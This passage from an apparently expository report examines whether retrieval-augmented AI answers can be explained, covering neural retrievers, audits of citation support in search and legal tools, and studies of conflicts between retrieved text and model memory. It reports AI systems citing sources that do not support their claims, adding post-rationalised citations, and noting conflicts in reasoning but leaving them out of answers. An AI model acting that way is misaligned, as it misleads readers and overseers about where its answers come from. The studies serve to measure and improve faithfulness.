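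Shared words are an even weaker guide in computer code, where two programs can do the same thing with different names. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) measured how often a search for code ranked a working solution first. BM25 did so for 5.8% of queries and the best embedding model for 33.1%. They placed a working solution in the top ten for 42.2% and 100% of queries, respectively. On BEIR, a standard collection of search tests from many fields, Velev scored retrievers from 0 to 1 on how high they ranked relevant documents within the top ten. BM25 averaged 0.427, and NV-Embed-v2, the best of 33 retrievers, averaged 0.612.

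An operator who cares about explanation therefore can't simply choose BM25 and accept a small loss. But when BM25 fails, the cause is at least readable. An auditor who suspects an omission can list the drug's other names and search for each.

### Attempts to make neural search readable

Some neural retrievers keep BM25's list of words but let a network choose the weights. SPLADE, the best known, uses a language model that learned to fill in missing words. At each position in a text, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary, and SPLADE keeps the highest score that each entry gets:

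*w*ⱼ = max over positions *i* of log(1 + ReLU(*s*ᵢⱼ))

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the model's score for vocabulary entry *j* at position *i*, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. To compare a query with a passage, the system multiplies their weights for each entry and adds up the products.

A passage about Coumadin can have a weight for "warfarin" without containing the word. Every part of the score still belongs to a vocabulary entry, so a reader can see that the passage matched on "warfarin". The reader can't see why the network added that word, but this leaves less unexplained than an ordinary embedding does, and people can usually judge whether the added word is sensible. The loss in quality is also modest. SPLADE-v3 averaged 0.508 on BEIR in Velev's comparison, and it beat all the other retrievers on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches.

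ColBERT takes a different approach. It keeps an embedding for each token instead of one for the whole passage. For each token in the query, it finds the closest token in the passage, and the score is the sum of those closeness values:

score = Σ over query tokens *i* of max over passage tokens *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)

An engineer can print the token matches as a table of pairs, which might show that "warfarin" matched "Coumadin" and "bleeding" matched "bleeding". The table shows which matches contributed to the score, but each match still compares two unreadable embeddings, and a token's embedding also depends on the words around it.

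Keeping more embeddings also eases the capacity problem. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructed collections for which a single embedding would have to be exponentially long to rank every relevant document above the others, while a set of token embeddings could stay reasonably small. A ColBERT-style model put 84% of the correct documents in the top ten on LIMIT. But the approach has weaknesses with long descriptions. *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested such models on searches for half-remembered things, where the median query was 121 words long, and found that training on a small set of examples made the results 16 to 29% worse. A reader would also need some time to go through a table of 121 words and their matches.

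Other researchers try to translate existing embeddings into words. As Fayyaz and colleagues recount, Ram and colleagues (2023) projected the embeddings of dense retrievers onto a vocabulary, which gives each embedding a list of associated words. They found that the retrievers relied heavily on overlapping words. The list helps describe an embedding, but the retriever doesn't use it to compute the score, so it can leave out whatever made one passage rank above another.

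### A vocabulary inside dense retrievers

Clavié and colleagues also searched with the extracted vocabulary. Their method, Latent Terms, starts with a trained dense retriever and leaves it unchanged. They feed it ordinary web text and record the numbers it produces for each token. They then train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild those numbers from a list of 32,768 features, of which only 16 can be active for any token. This training takes less than two hours on one graphics processor and uses no questions paired with correct answers.

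For each passage, the system then adds up how strongly each feature was active, takes the square root, and uses the result in the BM25 formula in place of a word's count. BM25 suits these features because a few are very common and many are rare, as with words.

| Retriever | BEIR, own scoring | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT top ten, own scoring | LIMIT top ten, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 2.1% | 41.4% |
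| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | not reported | not reported |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 84.3% | 79.9% |

Contriever and Nomic, which use one embedding per passage, did at least as well with Latent Terms as with their own scoring. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps an embedding per token, did worse with Latent Terms. The same method scored only 0.245 on BEIR when applied to BERT, a language model without retrieval training, so the useful features seem to come from learning to retrieve. Contriever's jump on LIMIT shows that its network had captured much of the information needed to answer the questions, but this information was lost when the system reduced each passage to one embedding and compared it with another.

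The features are less readable than the word "vocabulary" suggests. Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort them into three kinds and checked 500 of its labels by hand. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". Around 10% respond to a narrow idea, such as buying or purchasing. More than half respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology or software development. If two passages are both about blood thinners, a feature for "medicine" does little to explain why one ranked higher.

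Latent Terms also explains only its own ranking. Its score with Contriever is very different from Contriever's normal score, and even with Nomic, where the averages are nearly equal, the two methods do well on different datasets. An operator who wants the explanation therefore has to use Latent Terms as the retriever. For a system with one embedding per passage, this seems worthwhile because search quality is no worse and each point of a passage's score belongs to a feature that someone can look up. But people still have to trust the feature labels, and Clavié and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders can miss features and may depend on their training text.

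### Hybrid search and rerankers

Deshpande and Sundararaman call it standard practice to run keyword and neural search side by side. This makes sense because keyword search with BM25 finds exact names, while neural search with embeddings finds paraphrases. The system then has to merge two lists whose scores are on different scales. A common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. A passage that ranks first on the keyword list and 40th on the neural list gets 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026. A passage that ranks fifth on both gets 0.031, so it places higher in the merged list.

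The merged score is easy to recompute from a passage's ranks in the keyword and neural searches, but nobody can explain the neural rank. Merging also discards how far apart the passages scored. A passage may have ranked first in the keyword search by a wide margin because it contained a rare drug name, but after merging, that rank counts the same as a narrow first place.

A reranker usually determines the final order of the passages. It doesn't compare embeddings, so their limits don't apply to it, which is why Gemini could solve the small version of LIMIT. However, it can't recover a passage that the first search left out, and a typical reranker outputs a score without an explanation. A language model can write a reason next to its ranking, but that reason may be post-rationalised, just as a citation may be, so it is only a hypothesis about how the model decided and needs testing.

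Logs from each stage can show where a passage was dropped. Suppose a report of dangerous bleeding was 12th on the keyword list, 8th on the neural list and 31st after reranking, and the generator received the top 20. Both searches found the report, but the reranker pushed it below the cutoff. To learn why, an engineer has to experiment, for example by rerunning the reranker with a shorter report or with the warning moved to the first sentence.

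## Whether cited sources support the answer

The second premise of the argument is that the cited passage supports the claim. This is easier to test than the first premise, because an auditor needs only the answer and the pages it links to, not the retriever or its logs. Researchers have tested commercial products this way since 2023 and have reported support rates from 47% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a claim and which pages they checked it against.

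### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Paid annotators read the answers and the linked pages and applied the AIS test ("According to these pages, ..."). Their judgments gave two measures:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences about the outside world

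citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A system that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Two pages that each support only part of a sentence both count towards precision if together they support all of it.

Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. Recall was 68.7% for Perplexity but only 11.1% for YouChat, which often gave no citations. Bing Chat had the best precision, 89.5%, partly because it copied so much from the pages it found. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated sentences from those pages about biological evolution, so its answer was supported but didn't address the question.

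### An audit of 98,020 claims

A sentence can contain several facts, and a cited page may support only some of them. Newer studies therefore split answers into atomic claims, each stating one fact. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this for the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches (7,583) and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

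A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into claims and rewrote them to make sense on their own. Other software fetched the pages that the overview cited. Grok then compared each claim with all of those pages and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, and a cited page states this |
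| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages give that time for 2025 and a typical length |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one cited page gives 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

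Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support, so 11.0% of the 98,020 claims were unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with one another. For 7.0%, the text the software could fetch did not address the claim. The median overview had support for 93% of its claims, and 41.9% of overviews had support for all of them. If each overview made a dozen claims and the unsupported ones were spread at random, only about a quarter of overviews would have none, so unsupported claims probably cluster in some overviews.

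Each step of the method can go wrong. Two annotators checked how Grok had split 100 overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but 273 facts were missing, so about 17% of the facts were never checked. Grok also had instructions to leave out advice and recommendations.

Web pages can change before the software fetches them, which causes errors. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, mostly because the searches were about the weather and the forecasts had changed by then. The software also skipped social media and video sites. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

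The labels look reliable. Annotators agreed with 98 of 100, and in the other two Grok had overstated the support. However, the annotators worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues also found that 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On a credibility score from 0 to 1, cited sites averaged 0.73 and first-page results 0.61, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the cited sites. They conclude that a source's quality is largely independent of how faithfully the answer reports it, so better sources alone would not fix unsupported claims. This is plausible, since a model can misreport a good page, but they report no statistic relating the two.

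### Medical questions

A second audit of the same product gave a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which doctors have written grading criteria for each question. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages said this.

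The judge this time was HallOumi, a small entailment model, which means that it estimates whether one text follows from another. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that it could check against a citation. HallOumi was stricter than people, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected the figure using 100 statements that people had also judged. HallOumi accepted 76.1% of the statements that people found supported (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9% of those they found unsupported (its specificity). The correction is

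corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected support rate is therefore 56.7%, but with only 100 statements to calibrate it, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

These figures leave out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would have, lowers the corrected rate to about 40%. Readers might most want sources for high-risk questions, but 17.6% of overviews for those questions had none, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

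Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the rest, and those without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). The answers may come mostly from parametric knowledge, with citations added afterwards to fit them. An entailment model cannot test this explanation because it only compares two texts.

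### Court cases and news articles

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools built on professional databases rather than the open web. They asked 202 questions and scored the answers by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited law that supported it, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The remaining answers were refusals or lacked citations.

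Lexis+ AI was accurate for 65% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research for 41% and Ask Practical Law AI for about 20%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in a third of its answers, and each of the other two did so in more than a sixth. These tests date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool.

The mistakes were often hard to spot because the cited cases were real. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. These errors are better evidence than the Google audit that an answer can cite good sources and still misrepresent them.

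The *Lopez* error also shows how an automated check could fail. A court usually describes an old rule before rejecting it. HallOumi splits a long document into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens and accepts a sentence if any window supports it. It could therefore accept a sentence that states the old rule as current law because one window describes the rule, even though the next window contains the rejection.

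Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and suppresses citations to any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter leaves the false claim in the answer but removes the link that would have shown readers the case was overruled.

Sometimes the link itself is wrong. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original article within the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity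 got 37% wrong and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers.

Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages, so readers couldn't use those links to check the answers. Some tools also linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original. A copy may support a claim, but it can mislead readers about who published the story.

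### Why the rates differ

| Study | Answers collected | What the researchers judged | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | February–March 2023 | Sentences | The sentence's own citations | 51.5% supported |
| Magesh and colleagues | March–May 2024 | Whole answers | The law as it stood | About 20 to 65% accurate |
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | Identification of an article | The known original | More than 60% wrong |
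| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Single facts | Every page the overview cites | 89.0% supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Paragraphs and bullet points | The statement's own citations | 56.7% supported, after correction |

These figures don't form a trend. The Tow Center tested whether tools could find the source of a quotation, which is a different task from citing a source that supports a claim. The legal researchers marked a whole answer as wrong if it contained one false statement, which penalizes long answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which may explain part of the gap between them.

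The two Google audits are harder to reconcile, because they tested the same product five months apart. The medical subject alone does not explain the difference, since the 74 health overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit had the highest support rate of any topic, 94.8%. The type of question probably matters more. Three-quarters of the trending searches were three words or shorter, and half were about sports, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. But when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at their shorter questions, HallOumi's support rate rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%.

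The methods also differ in two ways that favour the higher figure. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the citations attached to the statement. If an overview cites eight pages and puts the wrong link beside a claim, the claim still passes the first test as long as one of the other seven pages supports it. Few readers would search those seven pages, so the second test is closer to what a reader does. Grok also left out advice, which is common in medical answers, so Xu and colleagues' audit would probably have skipped the instruction to keep the child awake.

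Google may also have changed the product between April and September. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much each of these differences matters. For now, it seems reasonable to expect roughly one in ten facts to be unsupported when someone looks up a news event. For a detailed medical question, perhaps two in five statements with a link are not supported by the linked page.

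### Whether readers check

A citation that doesn't support the answer does less harm if readers open the link and notice. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. Some saw answers with one or five citations, and could see a source's address by moving the mouse over its number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. That figure probably overstates how often they checked sources, because someone who sees an address may not read the page.

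Studies of real searches have had similar results. According to Pew Research Center research cited by Agnoli and colleagues, people who see an AI Overview click on fewer search results and rarely check the overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. That figure does not count clicks on the overview's own links, but it suggests that many people stop at the summary.

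Citations nevertheless make people trust an answer more. Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of US adults, as part of an experiment with 4,927 participants. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them. It made no detectable difference to trust whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. The effect of adding links was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, including inflation and jobs replaced by AI. People with less education responded to links more strongly.

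Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, and that one citation worked as well as five. They write in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but their results only partly support this. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, and they did not raise trust when people inspected them. Most people did not inspect them, but when they did, the answers' average rating was 7.55 out of 10, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

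In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the software then searched Google for pages that matched it. Even the relevant citations were therefore post-rationalised, but they still raised trust.

Checking an answer's citations takes far longer than reading the answer, which helps explain why readers don't do it. The median AI Overview contains 12 claims and cites 8 pages, and Liu and colleagues' trained annotators needed about four minutes to assess one answer with citations. Checking later may not work, because the citations change. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same search on different days, the set of cited pages was identical in only 0.24% of cases. An operator that wants to know whether its citations support its answers therefore has to save each answer with the text of the cited pages, and pay someone to compare a sample of the answers with their sources.

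## When the model's memory and the retrieved text disagree

The argument's third premise is that the cited passage produced the claim. This is easiest to test when the passage and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers, so researchers deliberately create such knowledge conflicts.

### Swapping Germany for Taiwan

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used counterfactual substitution to make passages contradict a model's memory. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in World War I, and its passage states that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. When their software replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage, the model still answered "Germany", from memory.

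They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substituted one. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio was below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

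The ratio excludes answers that match neither version. When the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" in a passage was changed from "the crazy chicken" to "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Editing a passage can therefore change the model's answer to one that doesn't come from the passage.

Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on less relevant passages were more likely to ignore the altered passages later. Training with a poor retriever seems to make a generator rely less on retrieved text.

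### What decides which answer wins

Swapping a name often leaves clues to the original. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", after which ChatGPT still named Washington as the capital. They instead had ChatGPT write a complete new passage in favour of each false answer. They then mixed these passages with others that agreed with the model's original answer. On questions about people, films and other entities, the memorization ratios were:

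| Passages for the original answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When the models saw only passages that contradicted their original answers, they almost always adopted the passages' answer. But when GPT-4 saw one passage that agreed with its original answer and two that disagreed, it still gave that answer half the time. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time when it saw evidence for both sides. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. PaLM 2 kept its original answer 38.6% of the time when the agreeing passage came first and 72.2% when the contradicting passage came first.

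In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how a model's confidence in its own answer and the size of the error in a document affect whether the model follows the document. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the documents by different amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which their source gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to match a document that gave 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

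When their own answers were right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models followed documents less often when they had initially assigned a high probability to their own answer. In the subject area where this effect was largest, each extra 10 percentage points of probability lowered the chance of following the document by 4.5 points.

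Whether a fact changes over time also matters. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that a passage overrides a model's memory of static facts more easily than its memory of temporal or disputed ones. This is a problem for operators, who often need retrieval because facts change.

Newer models still readily follow a single passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first given its own answer in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and to about 71% for the best-known subjects.

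Instructions had a much larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. These figures may not carry over to ordinary retrieval, since a model may treat a bare sentence before a question as a premise the user wants it to accept.

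Models don't always follow long passages either. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,000 multi-paragraph passages for *FaithEval*, each supporting a false answer to a school science question, for example that wood is magnetic. They told models to use only the passage and counted the false answer as correct. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later review of such tests, models often answered from common sense instead.

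In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave FaithEval passages to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They also wrote false documents about health, economics and psychology for 86 questions that every model could reliably answer unaided. The models mostly rejected the FaithEval passages but adopted most of the false answers in the new documents. The new documents were more plausible, as errors in a real document store usually are.

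### Inside the network

A language model has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to supply many stored facts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small set of attention heads that copy information from the input to the output, and linked their activity to whether a model stays faithful to its input. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Sun and colleagues that traced unfaithful answers to copying heads that lose the text they attended to and to feed-forward layers that add too much stored knowledge.

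Researchers can sometimes change a model's answer by adjusting one attention head. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts that gave a false capital for a country and found a head that favoured the capital the model had memorized. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 switched 86% of the memorized answers to the false capital in the prompt.

Pushing a model the other way is harder, perhaps because some heads that favour true answers don't supply facts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found two such heads in GPT-2 small. Both attended mainly to the false word in the prompt and seem to suppress copying of it. Disabling both reduced correct recall from 4.13% to 0.65%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that these heads suppress copying in general, even when the prompt is true. If so, strengthening them would make a model ignore good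 passages as well as bad ones.

Nobody can yet use these attention heads to tell where an answer came from. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched between favouring memory and favouring the prompt when the conflict changed slightly. Much of the work on single heads also used small models and one-word answers.

### Making the generator follow the passage

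Context-aware decoding makes a model rely more on the passage without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, with and without the passage. Each run gives every possible next token *y* a score, called a logit. The method combines the two:

new score(*y*) = (1 + α) · logit(*y* | passage, question) − α · logit(*y* | question)

The adjustment further raises a token's score if the passage had already raised it. The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

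In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA still answers that the country has won two. Suppose the logits are as follows, and "Two" and "Three" are the only possible answers:

| | "Two" | "Three" | Probability of "Three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| With the document | 2.0 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7 | 85% |

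The document raised the score of "Three", but not enough to overtake "Two". Context-aware decoding doubles the scores computed with the document and subtracts the scores computed without it, which puts "Three" ahead.

On questions with substituted answers, the method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the unaltered questions, the model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which had already trained on those unaltered questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. The method roughly doubles the computation, and it cannot check whether the passage is correct, so if the document wrongly listed four wins, the same formula would favour "Four".

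Training can have a larger effect. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to their training data, so that the model could no longer succeed by answering from memory. The memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which were unlike the training data, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%, but accuracy on the original training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. Part of that drop is a loss of memorized answers, which matters little if the retriever finds the right passage, but more if it doesn't.

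*Context-DPO* (2024) contrasts pairs of answers to questions whose passages contain false facts. It labels the answer that repeats the passage "faithful" and the one that gives the real fact "stubborn". Those labels make sense if the passage is a correction that the model hasn't learned, but not if the passage is wrong.

### Follow the store or correct it

The store is usually more accurate than the model's memory, which is a good reason to follow it. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the ClashEval questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. Suppose a model's memory is right for half of 1,000 questions, the store is right for 95%, and their errors are independent. Compared with relying on memory, always following the store would gain the 475 questions that only the store gets right and lose the 25 that only the memory gets right.

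Following the retrieved text also keeps responsibility clear. If an answer is wrong, somebody can find the error in a document and fix it. Some documents, such as a company's new refund policy, should override whatever the model has learned.

But the 25 losses may include the most harmful answers. Wu and colleagues mention Google's AI summaries, which included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because of mistaken or satirical web pages. An attacker could do more harm by planting a passage.

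A generator could instead compare its confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the answer it gives after reading the retrieved text. Wu and colleagues tested a version that ranks the probability of each answer against those of other answers produced the same way, with or without documents, and keeps the model's own answer if it ranks higher. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model followed false documents about two-thirds less often, but rejected correct ones about four times as often.

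That tradeoff is good on ClashEval, which contains many deliberate errors, but probably bad for a well-maintained document store. If the same rates applied to the 500 questions above on which only one source is right, GPT-4o would choose the wrong source about 35 times without the method and about 85 times with it.

Silent correction also makes the document store a poor guide to the model's answers. When an extra zero made the olanzapine document say 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which was safer than the document's figure but still wrong. A reader who opened the source would find a different number with no explanation, and the pharmacist in charge of the document would not learn about the error.

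A generator also can't easily distinguish an error in a retrieved passage from an update, since both contradict what it learned in training. For example, a correct page naming Enrique Lores as PayPal's CEO contradicts what a model trained before March 2026 learned. A generator that corrects retrieved passages will therefore sometimes undo edits that people made to fix its answers.

Following the retrieved text seems the better default for an inspectable system, as long as somebody reviews what goes into the document store. Nobody reviews the open web, so the case for letting the generator reject a passage is stronger there. Operators can partly choose between these policies through their instructions, as Jeripity Venkata's results show. Users usually don't see those instructions, so they can't tell whether an answer reflects the documents or the model's judgment of them.

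### Reporting the conflict

The generator could also give the document's answer and add that it contradicts what the model learned in training. The reader then knows where each answer came from, and the store's owner learns about a possible error. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested related skills in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. According to Luo and colleagues, the models had to find the exact words in conflict and give both answers.

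Models usually don't flag such conflicts without being asked. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the answers flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. The most common failure was to adopt the false answer without comment. In a second set of tests, the models had to use the documents for tasks such as writing a leaflet. They flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. In Abbas and colleagues' substitution tests, Qwen2.5-14B objected to about a quarter of the altered passages, and smaller Qwen models almost never did.

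GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused high-stakes tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models sometimes noted a conflict in their reasoning and then left it out of the answer. An operator who keeps the reasoning text could recover some of these warnings. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so a direct instruction to report conflicts might produce more warnings.

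Models can also miss disagreements between passages. In *Who's Who* (2024), models generally did better when the passages gave many different answers than when there were only a few, which suggests that models overlook small conflicts.

More warnings would not always help readers. In the example of 1,000 questions, the store and the memory disagree about 525 times if they also differ on the 25 questions that both get wrong. The document is correct in 475 of those cases, so if the generator flagged every conflict, about nine in ten warnings would be about a correct document. Readers would soon ignore them. It may be better to send the warnings to the store's owner, who can check each document once and dismiss repeats.

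### When the passages do not contain the answer

Sometimes the retrieved text doesn't conflict with the model's memory because it doesn't answer the question. Ming and colleagues tested this by removing the evidence from passages and telling models to answer "unknown" if the information was missing. In one example, the question is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used transit in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. Accuracy was between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower than with the original passages. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%.

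In *Sufficient Context*, Joren (2024) found that strong models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5) answered well when the retrieved passages contained enough information, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when they didn't. Smaller models often abstained or invented answers even when the passages were sufficient.

Irrelevant passages can also stop a model from answering from memory. Xie and colleagues took questions that ChatGPT had answered consistently from memory and added one irrelevant passage. ChatGPT then gave its earlier answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time.

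A test of abstention has to include both passages that contain enough information to answer the question and passages that don't, because a model that always answers "unknown" would get a perfect score on the second kind. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests the same question with one passage of each kind, and checks that the model answers with the first and abstains with the second.

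Always abstaining when the passages are insufficient would be too strict for some uses. Joren found cases in which a passage did not fully answer the question but still helped the model get it right, perhaps by supplying one missing step. Joren therefore estimates whether the passages are sufficient and uses the estimate to help decide when to abstain. An operator could also save the estimate with each answer. If the passages were insufficient and the generator answered anyway, an auditor would know that at least part of the answer came from parametric knowledge or a guess, even if the answer cites a passage.

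## Whether the cited source produced the answer

When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the answer shows which of the two the model followed. Usually they agree. In the example of the German capital, the model answers "Berlin" whether it uses the page or its memory. The third premise, that the cited passage produced the claim, is hardest to test when the two agree, and testing it then requires disturbing the system and observing what changes.

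### Moving a citation with a few planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites the passage it used. If it does, adding irrelevant text to a different passage should not change the citation. They gave questions and five Wikipedia passages to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked again.

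Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer. The abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But the 57% comes from the setting where the model was most likely to cite the altered passage, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

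*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15% of claims across three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages.

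They also worked out how often the model would have cited each passage without the planted words. It would never have cited the previously uncited passages, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and it would always have cited the passages it had already cited for another sentence. Counting every citation of the already-cited passages would give a rate of 79 to 90% that the planting did not cause.

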